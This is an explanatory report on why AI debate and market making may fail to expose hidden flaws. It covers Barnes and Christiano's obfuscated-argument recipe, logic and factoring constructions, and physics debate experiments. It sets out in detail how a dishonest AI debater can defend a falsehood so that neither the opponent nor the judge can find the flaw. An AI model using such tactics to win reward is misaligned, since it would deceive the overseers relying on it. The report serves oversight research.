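# Why adversarial incentives in AI debate and market making fail to expose hidden flaws

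## Debate, market making and the assumption that a paid opponent finds errors

AI debate and market making are two proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. A person who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one, but may have no way to tell whether a thousand-page proof is sound. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Both proposals reward an AI system for arguing against what another one puts forward. Debate rewards whichever system wins in front of a judge, while market making rewards a system for shifting the judge's belief. The judge is a human or a model standing in for one.

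Debate and market making both assume that an opponent with a reason to expose an error will expose it. In one well-documented case from the history of mathematics, competent readers took eleven years to expose an error.

In July 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the mathematician William Story read the paper before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe won great acclaim. Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published his objection to the proof in 1890.

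Kempe's method colours a map one region at a time, and runs into difficulty when a region has five neighbours that already use all four colours. Kempe worked with chains, connected stretches of regions in only two colours, because swapping the two colours throughout a chain keeps the colouring legal. In the hard case, two of the five neighbours are green, with another neighbour between them. Kempe made two swaps, one to recolour each green neighbour, so that the middle region could be green. Either swap is safe alone, but the first can break the barrier that made the second safe, and the second then turns another neighbour green. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, programmed the method to see how often this happens. It never happens on maps of eight or fewer regions. On five known counterexamples, the method failed for only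 a minority of the orders in which the regions can be coloured, from a small fraction of one per cent to about 14 per cent. A reader in 1880 who tried a few small maps by hand would most likely have seen the method succeed.

Recognising the error took much less. Heawood supplied a map, and anyone can carry out the two swaps on it and watch green come back. Kempe himself reported the mistake to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not mend it. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, describes the flaw as a subtlety that had escaped the rest of the mathematical community. (The theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by computer in 1976, so Heawood brought down the argument and left the conclusion standing. The flaws that matter most in supervising AI are those whose correction would bring down the conclusion as well.)

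### The rules of debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a debate game. Two models receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, after which a judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The debates serve as a training signal, and after training a user can take the model's answer without running a debate.

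No rule forces either model to defend a falsehood. In a contested case, "honest debater" means the model defending the answer it believes correct, and "dishonest debater" means the model defending one it believes false.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects will change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii partway through, because switching would concede that Bali was a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska.

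Such an exchange is based on an argument tree, in which a claim is split into subclaims and each subclaim is split again, down to steps that the judge can check directly. The full justification for an answer may be the entire tree, which is far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single path down the tree, because at each level the opponent picks one subclaim to contest and the debate leaves the others unexamined. To win, the opponent needs only one flaw, meaning a false subclaim or an invalid step whose correction would overturn the conclusion.

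A claim that splits in two at each of twenty levels ends in about a million checkable steps, and the judge looks at only one. The judge's only evidence about the rest is that the opponent chose not to challenge them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players at OpenAI, described one debater as having the tree in its head and the other as traversing it to look for a flawed leaf. If the traversal ends at a sound leaf, the judge may trust the tree. But she added that a transcript is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was raising all the relevant criticisms.

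Irving and colleagues state their own version of the proviso as the central claim of their proposal: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard it as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, and they offered one small experiment in its favour. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit. Each announced a digit, one truthfully and one not, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge network, six in all. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of the images from six random pixels. When the debaters picked the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit from the start, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent. This is a real advantage for honesty, but the players were search programs that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before every move and could consult the judge in each, and a small image has few pixels to try. Revealing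 pixels were therefore easy to find, so the experiment provides little evidence about lies that are hard to refute.

### What the complexity result takes for granted

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class P. If a model hands H a proposed solution to check, H reaches the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are quick to verify. An opponent who may reply raises the level again, because Alice now needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. Longer debates stack these requirements:

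∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob answers, she has a further statement, and so on, with H accepting at the end. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question q, the formula covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in debate yields the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting exponentially many objects when each is easy to check.

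Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob chooses again, and after n rounds one number remains, which the judge tests for primality. With n = 40, the range holds about a trillion numbers, and the judge does about forty subtractions and one primality test.

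Bob, however, has to know the true count, or something nearly as good, to point at the false half. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for this takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. At n = 200, the judge's work is still easy, but Bob faces about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer will finish. The protocol leaves the exponential work to the debaters, and the theorem still holds because it assumes they have unlimited computing power and limits only the judge's.

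Irving and colleagues say that these are analogies and that they do not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. Barnes called the assumption of unbounded debaters "totally unreasonable" in the interview with Filan. Researchers working on debate did not need the assumption to be literally true, though. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020) that the hope was for a trained model to represent compactly a problem that looks exponentially large in human terms, and to unpack only the disputed part for the judge. After their experiments, they thought this too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only those conclusions that the debater's own resources suffice to verify. This covers far less than PSPACE, although it may still be well beyond what an unaided human could check.

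### Four conditions for exposing an error

Market making also depends on a capable opponent. In Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a model called the market maker predicts what the judge will finally believe, and an adversary is rewarded for giving the judge arguments that move that belief away from the prediction. When no argument from the adversary changes the prediction, the scheme treats the prediction as what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant.

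For either scheme to expose an error, four things have to hold:

1. A flaw exists, in the sense of some particular step that one could point to.
2. The opponent can find it at a feasible cost.
3. The opponent gains by showing it.
4. The judge recognises it once shown.

This report introduces this division, which does not come from Irving and colleagues, though each item corresponds to a concern that they or later writers raised. Rewarding the opponent directly affects only whether it gains.

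A false conclusion usually rests on a flaw that an opponent could point out, but Irving and colleagues give an exception. Suppose the question is how a random process will turn out, and Alice reports a run in which each of a thousand steps came out in her favor. Each step is plausible, so Bob has no false step to point to, even though the run as a whole is extremely improbable. Sometimes he can name a statistic that behaves implausibly over the run, but Irving and colleagues doubt that one is always available. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), an essay on what debate could achieve with an unreliable judge, Abram Demski explicitly assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has one too. He finds this reasonable because it is hard to say what an indescribably bad argument would be, but he does not claim to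 have shown it.

Irving and colleagues worried that judges would show belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion is already agreeable, and that judges would have to check inferences full of words they do not understand. They address the second problem by repeatedly narrowing the dispute. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that if left adjoints are unique, and forgetful functors are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, then the free functor is unique. Demski imagines a worse judge, who approves any travelling salesman's route described as "peaceful" without checking the distances, but who can correct the mistake when someone explains it well. How far real judges can be corrected in this way is an important open question. In the discussion below the essay, Rohin Shah pointed out that if every argument, including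 honest ones, has some reply that convinces the judge, then the structure of the game does not distinguish honesty from dishonesty, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

Designers have considerable control over whether the opponent gains from exposing a flaw. Zero-sum rewards give each debater a motive to attack whatever the other says. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models for honesty but rejected the idea, because without a prior definition of honesty the two could collude on a consistent lie. Vojtech Kovarik, whom Demski quotes, gives an example of how a small change in the rewards can silence a debater. A debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5 per cent but bring a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks up if a confused judge means a draw, but keeps quiet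 if it means that both sides lose.

Demski proposed a scheme that is not zero-sum. After every turn, a player who seems to have defeated the previous argument gains one point, the defeated player loses two, and anyone may concede for zero points. The aim was to make honest concession better than defending a lost position. When pressed by Shah, Demski later admitted that he had little argument for preferring this scheme to zero-sum scoring, but his analysis still shows the limits of changing the scoring rule. He writes that whether a player should challenge a lie or concede depends on how difficult the lie is to find and how easily the judge can be brought to see it. With his numbers, a challenge is worthwhile only if it is at least twice as likely to succeed as a dishonest reply to it. Other numbers would change that threshold but would not make the lie easier to find. Demski observes that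 if refutation is so hard that opponents mostly do not attempt it, a player can lie freely.

Shah's reconstruction of the argument separates two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that every dishonest argument has a defeater, and the second is that the debaters can find a defeater if one exists. Demski hopes the second holds because true refutations may be easier to find than convincing false ones. He offers no proof, and prime counting is a reason for caution. In that example, a refutation exists and the judge would recognise it, but the work needed to find it grows exponentially.

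Matching the debaters' strength only partly solves this problem. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may lie in ways he cannot refute, and they propose using the same network for both. Equal strength rules out lies that only Alice understands, but not lies whose flaws are too hard for either debater to find. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob would then know that Alice is lying but might still be unable to locate the flaw in her argument.

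Reward does improve the search indirectly, because over many rounds of training it selects for models that are good at spotting errors. Similarly, a large prize in 1880 might have drawn more readers to Kempe's paper and led one of them to Heawood's map some years earlier. This works when a feasible search exists and has not yet been done. When no feasible search exists, a larger reward doesn't help, and the dishonest debater has a strong incentive to steer the argument toward such cases. Barnes and Christiano found human debaters doing this on physics questions with what they call obfuscated arguments, where both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong.

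## How a false argument hides its flaw from both debaters

A debater can write a false argument without knowing which step is false, as long as it divides the argument at points where it can't tell which part fails. Its opponent, which may be a copy of the same model, can't tell either.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the simplest obfuscated argument, in which a claim breaks into several subclaims and only one of them is false. An opponent who does not know which one is false can only guess.

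### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

Both debaters can know by some other route that the conclusion is false. This happened to Barnes while she was playing both sides of a debate, according to *Writeup*, her account with Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate experiments in late 2019. The question was how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine.

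The dishonest side based its argument on Bernoulli's principle, which states that pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid moves faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure than the other. Higher pressure makes water squirt further, so water from that pipe should squirt further. Barnes, arguing for the honest side, was fairly sure this was wrong but could not identify the false step.

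A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, which is shorter. Barnes and her colleagues did not want to rely on that, because comparing two large arguments as wholes does little to help a judge who is unfamiliar with the subject.

Barnes and Christiano attribute the difficulty to how experts know things. A physicist may trust an energy argument because it has worked on many earlier problems. That experience justifies confidence in the answer, but it may be unrelated to the long chain of small steps that a layperson could follow, so it doesn't help the physicist find the faulty step.

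### The recipe

In their 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for making such arguments on purpose. The dishonest debater starts with the answer it has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent challenges either claim, the debater defends it by the same method.

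If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or the step from the subclaim to the answer is flawed, because a true statement can't imply a false one. The honest debater knows that the argument has a flaw, but the subclaim and the step are equally likely to contain it.

The 50 per cent figure matters because if the subclaim had a 90 per cent chance of being true even when the answer was wrong, the honest debater would attack the implication and be right nine times out of ten.

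After many repetitions, the dishonest debater may end up defending a true statement, in which case no objection can succeed. Otherwise, it has collected many false but substantial statements that it can now assume, and a false conclusion follows easily from them. The debater does not need to know which of these has happened.

### The recipe in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic, where the reader can trace the flaw exactly. The notation A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false.

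Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. It picks some proposition A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and asserts:

- A
- A ⇒ F

The assertions A and A ⇒ F together imply F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true and true if A is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is therefore false, and which one depends on whether A is true.

The debater now splits each assertion again, using a fresh 50 per cent proposition each time. With B it defends A, and with C it defends A ⇒ F. This gives four claims:

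- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The top two claims imply A, and the bottom two imply A ⇒ F, so the four together still imply F.

Suppose that A is true. Both claims in support of A are implications with A as their conclusion, and an implication with a true conclusion is always true. The flaw must then be in the defence of A ⇒ F, since A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false, while the longer claim below it is true because its premise is false. If C is false, C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true because its premise is false, and the longer claim is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false.

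Suppose instead that A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are both implications that have it as their conclusion. The flaw is in the defence of A, where exactly one of two claims is false. The false claim is B ⇒ A if B is true, and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A if B is false.

| A | The proposition that matters | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
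| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

In every case, exactly one of the four claims is false. If A, B and C are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each claim has a 1/4 chance of being the false one.

Although the claim B ⇒ A looks contrived, it fits the recipe because it is certain to be true if A is true and has an even chance of being true if A is false. B alone would be a worse choice because, if A were true and B false, the debater would be defending a true claim with a false one, which would give the opponent a second flaw to find.

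The example is artificial in that anyone who could find out whether A is true, and then whether B or C is, would reach the flaw in two steps. For the flaw to stay hidden, these propositions must be too hard for either debater to settle, while the claims at the bottom of the tree remain easy to check one at a time. Arithmetic has many such propositions, though logic alone gives no reason to expect them.

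### What random checking can find

Each further round of splitting doubles the number of claims at the bottom of the tree but still leaves only one false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims. Someone who checks 100 of these at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. Twenty rounds produce more than a million claims, and 100 random checks would then find the false one about once in 10,000 attempts.

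Because a debate follows only one path down the tree, an honest debater who guesses at each of ten splits reaches the false claim once in 1,024 debates. The dishonest debater needs a new proposition only for the claim in dispute at each level, so ten propositions are enough to hide one flaw among 1,024 places.

An honest debater with partial insight can still fail in most debates. A debater who picks the correct side 70 per cent of the time at each split gets all ten right in under 3 per cent of debates. At 90 per cent accuracy per split, the debater succeeds in about 35 per cent.

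If ten of the 1,024 claims were false, 100 random checks would find at least one about 64 per cent of the time, and if a hundred were false, they would almost certainly find one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That is true if the argument is small enough to search, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

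They add that the debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both sides could write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them from end to end.

### Flaws hidden in arithmetic

Unlike the logic example, counting has middle steps that take a lot of computation and final steps that take little. In the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, the opponent always knew which half's count was false. Barnes and colleagues changed this assumption. Their debaters can count exactly within short intervals, but for longer ones they have only estimates, with errors that average out to zero. The exception is one long interval, for which both debaters know the exact total.

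The dishonest debater overstates that total by a small number k. It estimates the counts for the two halves and finds they fall short of its false total by about k. It adds half of the shortfall to each estimate and presents the results as exact. The honest debater knows the total is wrong, but it has only the same estimates, so it must choose a half at random. At the next split, the dishonest debater has only about half as much exaggeration to hide.

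By the time the intervals are short enough to count, most of the claimed counts are likely to be correct. Suppose the debater's estimates are good, but it overstated the total by 8, and the interval is halved twenty times. About eight of the million or so short intervals then have a wrong count, and an opponent who chooses at random reaches one of them about once in 131,000 debates.

Factoring is a starker case, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding any. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number is composite, and supports the test with a proof. The proof rests on two claims: that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma guarantees the test is right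 when it finds a number composite.

The dishonest debater picks a dividing line X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can judge, a factor is equally likely to be on either side. At least one of the two claims must be false. A debater who could always tell which side of a dividing line held a factor could find that factor by halving the range about 2,000 times, so reliably choosing the correct objection is as hard as factoring the number.

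*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay on the complexity theory of debate, extends the example from two ranges to many. The dishonest debater lists the ranges and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are wrong, because the number has only two prime factors. Writing the list takes the dishonest debater very little work, but the opponent has no better option than to check every range.

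Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would defeat a real debate, because it looks suspicious. The honest debater might convince the judge that searching a primality proof for mistakes is far easier than searching for factors. The judge could then treat the failure to find a mistake as evidence for the proof, without treating the failure to find factors as evidence that none exist. Barnes told Filan on AXRP (2021) that the proof would not be very long and that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than the factors. A judge could also recognise arguments of this kind and refuse to accept them. Barnes and Christiano believe that realistic obfuscated arguments have no such giveaway, noting that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

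It is unclear how many subjects allow the trick. In the discussion below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter observed that an obfuscated argument must spread the probability of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, perhaps in ways that researchers could recognise in advance. A reply distinguished factoring from everyday tasks such as finding the best example of something. In most such tasks, an opponent with more computing resources can expose a weak answer by finding a better one, but in factoring a searcher makes no visible progress until they find a factor.

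### Debates about physics

The OpenAI experiments provide the evidence that people can do this in ordinary language. Two people who understood a physics problem well debated it in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

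Researchers testing debate wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

Suitable judges were hard to find. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rushed through the transcripts. Workers from Positly, another recruiting service, also judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then introduced a short screening test and accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument carefully but could not work out the physics themselves.

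In many of the early failures, the debaters could locate the error. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. Displacement increased only under the first meaning, but the claim that water spilled over required the second. The dishonest debater could defend whichever claim the opponent challenged by switching to the meaning that made it true.

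The researchers dealt with this by means of cross-examination. A debater may put a question to a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know how the debate went on, so it can't fit its answer to the later dispute. (Nobody can copy a human, so the team had the players go back and replay the debate when an answer came as a surprise, and proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early part.)

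They also deducted a small part of a debater's score each time the debater chose which claim to examine next. Barnes explained on AXRP that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose these points several times and regain them by exposing the mistake, whereas a dishonest one loses points and finds nothing. Both rules help the judge use a debater's knowledge of where an error is, so they don't help in this way against an obfuscated argument, where neither debater has that knowledge.

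Barnes and Christiano published three argument trees that use the tactic, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each tree supports a wrong answer with subquestions and their answers, with further subquestions below those. The argument is flawed if an answer is clearly worse than the honest alternative or does not follow from the answers below it. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaw without examining every point in the tree. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

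A reader of the post noticed how little the honest debater knew in the ball problem. It gave the steps the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread their doubt equally among the steps.

Honest arguments can also be long and made of many small steps that all have to hold, so this structure is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees of arguments for correct answers. Each had more than twenty points, and much of it was still unexpanded. In one tree, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent.

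Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they can tell, one can build arguments of this kind for every physics question they studied. They give examples but do not report a success rate, how many attempts failed, how often judges accepted the wrong answer, or how long the honest debaters searched. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws, the answer was that they had not done so systematically.

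Barnes said on AXRP that the team had come up with a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. She was pessimistic herself, although she did not think other people should necessarily believe it on this evidence. She also thought her ability to spot a suspicious argument depended on the subject. In mechanics she might notice that someone had avoided a simpler energy argument, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

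*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) puts the finding more strongly and proposes a debate protocol in which hiding a flaw from both sides no longer helps a debater win. It says that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work" and takes this as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The debate about the two pipes supports the word "naturally", since Barnes ran into the problem there before she and Christiano had published a method for producing it. The published trees are weaker support, because the people who made them were looking for arguments that would break the protocol, and no model learned the strategy through training in these experiments.

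The logic and factoring examples show that such arguments exist, and the physics debates show that skilled people can write plausible ones in plain English, at least on a handful of questions. A proper test with other experts would tell us more, but even a reassuring result would be limited evidence, because people may not be naturally good at this strategy, while a machine learning model might be. This warning comes from the discussion below Barnes and Christiano's post, in the reply to a question about other experts.

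## Why the judge cannot credit an objection that names no flaw

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can tell the judge that some step must be wrong, but not which one. Barnes and Christiano point out that a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest debater can claim that the proof behind the primality test contains a mistake it can't locate.

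The judge then has two long arguments and hears the same complaint about each. Checking a few steps barely helps, because the honest argument has no false steps and the dishonest one has very few. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds them all correct, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50 per cent to about 53.

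In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper which implied that the main result of a 1989 paper by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky was false, but he did not show where their proof went wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky kept believing the result until autumn 2013.

Also in 1998, the *Annals of Mathematics* invited Thomas Hales to submit his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof consisted of 250 pages and more than three gigabytes of code and data. According to Plus, an online mathematics magazine, twelve experts gave up after four years of trying to verify it. The chief referee was 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it. According to an account quoted in *Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the reviewers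 had checked many specific assertions and found them "essentially correct in every case". Hales was right, whereas in Simpson's case there was a flaw that he could not name.

### Long arguments for true answers

Honest arguments in elementary physics are also long enough to face this objection. One argument tree that Barnes and Christiano drew for a correct answer had about 30 points with less than half of it expanded.

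The widest disagreement over a final claim in that tree was between about 100 and 96 per cent. Doubts this small still let the dishonest debater reject the whole argument while calling every step very likely true. If each of thirty independent steps has a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all thirty are right is about 29 per cent.

The judge often needs to be at least 99 per cent confident in a final claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". Even that confidence may not be enough, because a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of sixty independent steps should be only about 55 per cent sure that they all hold.

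Honest arguments can also have weak spots. In a tree about icebergs, Barnes and Christiano expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one point as it stood. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

### Who wins when nobody finds a flaw

The judge needs a rule for debates in which neither side locates a flaw. Barnes and colleagues assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Under this rule, a dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument wins if that argument is the only one examined. If both sides present arguments, the honest argument also stands, and the debate is a draw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

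A draw is a good result for a debater defending a falsehood. Debate works as a training signal only if honest answers receive more reward than dishonest ones, and in a draw both receive the same.

The rule also treats an opponent's silence as evidence. When a debate ended with no objection in dispute, Barnes and her colleagues told judges to assume that no remaining claim had an obvious objection the judges would have accepted, though the researchers were fairly sure that judges should not update this way. The right inference from silence depends on when debaters choose to object, which depends on how they expect the judge to interpret silence. For example, a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection more likely than that to win, however poor it is.

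Under the opposite rule, the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims that some step in it is wrong. The honest debater can then defeat every obfuscated argument without searching for the flaw, but the dishonest debater can use the same objection to defeat every true argument that is too long for the judge to check in full. Prover-estimator debate also puts the burden of proof on the debater making the argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it will reject some true arguments because it cannot tell them apart from false ones.

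Accepting a fixed fraction of the long arguments in which nobody has located a flaw, as a compromise between the two rules, doesn't help the judge tell true arguments from false ones. The judge accepts the same fraction of each, so if half the arguments are true, it is right half the time whatever the fraction is. If 70 per cent are true, the judge does best by accepting them all, but it would then be right 70 per cent of the time, which it could achieve without listening to the debate. The share of true arguments would probably also fall, because accepting everything rewards dishonest debaters for producing more obfuscated arguments.

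### Why a larger prize does not help

Let p be the honest debater's chance of locating the flaw, and W the prize for doing so. The expected gain from searching is p × W, minus the effort of the search. A debater who guesses at each of ten two-way splits has a p of 1/1,024, so a prize of 100 points makes the search worth about 0.1 points before effort is subtracted. Raising the prize to 100,000 points makes it worth about 98. The debater then has a good reason to search, but it still fails in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and the judge is no better informed.

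A designer could instead try to deter the dishonest debater with a heavy penalty whenever the flaw comes to light. If an undetected lie earns 1 point, lying stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 1,023 points. But ten more splits, which require only ten more propositions from the dishonest debater, would raise that threshold above a million. Penalties this large would also fall on honest debaters who made a slip somewhere in a long argument, and would teach them to avoid long arguments.

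### What each repair fixes

Barnes and her colleagues changed the rules of debate several times as they discovered new dishonest tactics.

Cross-examination is meant to deal with ambiguity. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left. The honest debater asks an earlier copy of its opponent whether the range includes 5. The copy says it doesn't, so the honest debater knows to object that the range contains only one prime.

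In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The argument assumes that the honest debater can predict its opponent's answers about every part of a huge computation and find the errors in them. Buhl and colleagues note that the result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, and that it remains unclear whether debate works when their computing power is limited.

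A debater with an obfuscated argument can answer every question consistently without relying on ambiguity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version of cross-examination in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate and asks whether a proposition is true. The honest debater could ask about the disputed conclusion itself, but if designers could rely on the model to answer that question honestly, they would not need the debate.

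Charging debaters for choosing the next claim prevents looping. When the chooser was picked at random, a dishonest debater could return to the same question on every turn it got, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could assess. Under the new rule, both debaters say whether they will pay to choose. If only one will, it chooses. If both will, one is picked at random, and if neither will, the debate ends. But an honest debater guessing its way through an obfuscated argument pays at every split and almost always ends at a true claim, just as a debater who was stalling would.

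As a third change, Barnes and Christiano adopted a proper scoring rule, under which a debater scores highest on average by stating the probability it believes. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater states this figure, while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the judge picks whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points over its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so it scores lower on average.

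Scoring rules let an honest debater admit uncertainty without losing for it. But in an obfuscated argument both debaters have the same information about each step, so the dishonest one can state the same small doubts without penalty. When the dishonest debater attacks a true argument, inventing doubts lowers its score only slightly. If it gives a step that is certain a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, it loses about 0.001 points, and the judge can impose that penalty only by distinguishing 99.9 per cent from certainty.

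Barnes and Christiano had debaters answer each question on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers were right, which comes closest to letting the honest debater express what it knows. Otherwise, if it gives claims A and B a 50 per cent chance each, it seems to allow that both might be true, even when it is sure they can't be. Under this rule, it can give A a 50 per cent chance and B, assuming A, no chance.

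This objection is precise, but it still doesn't lead the judge to the flaw. If exactly one of 1,024 claims is false, the honest debater gives the first claim a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. By the time it reaches the last claim, it has assumed that all the others are true, so it gives that claim no chance. A judge who checks the last claim directly will nearly always find that it is true, because the false claim came earlier. The honest debater then appears to be wrong even though it reasoned correctly.

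### Cases where more turns would help

Dishonest debaters can also win by stalling, or because their side of the question is easier to argue. In these cases the honest debater knows what to say but doesn't have time to say it. Kovařík and Carey (2019) model both cases mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

In the model, the world is a long list of features, and both debaters can see all of them. At each turn a debater reveals one feature. It has no reason to lie, since the judge could check the feature and penalise a lie. The judge reasons correctly from what it has seen but will consider only N features from each side. Each debater then loses points according to how far its answer is from the judge's final belief, and gains points according to how far off its opponent's answer is.

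Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a much longer argument than the other. An example is whether 20 particular features all have the value 1. If they do, the honest debater has to reveal all 20, while its opponent can use its turns to reveal irrelevant features. Suppose each side has ten turns and every feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After ten honest turns, the judge has seen ten features with the value 1 and no evidence against the true answer, but still gives that answer a chance of only 1 in 1,024.

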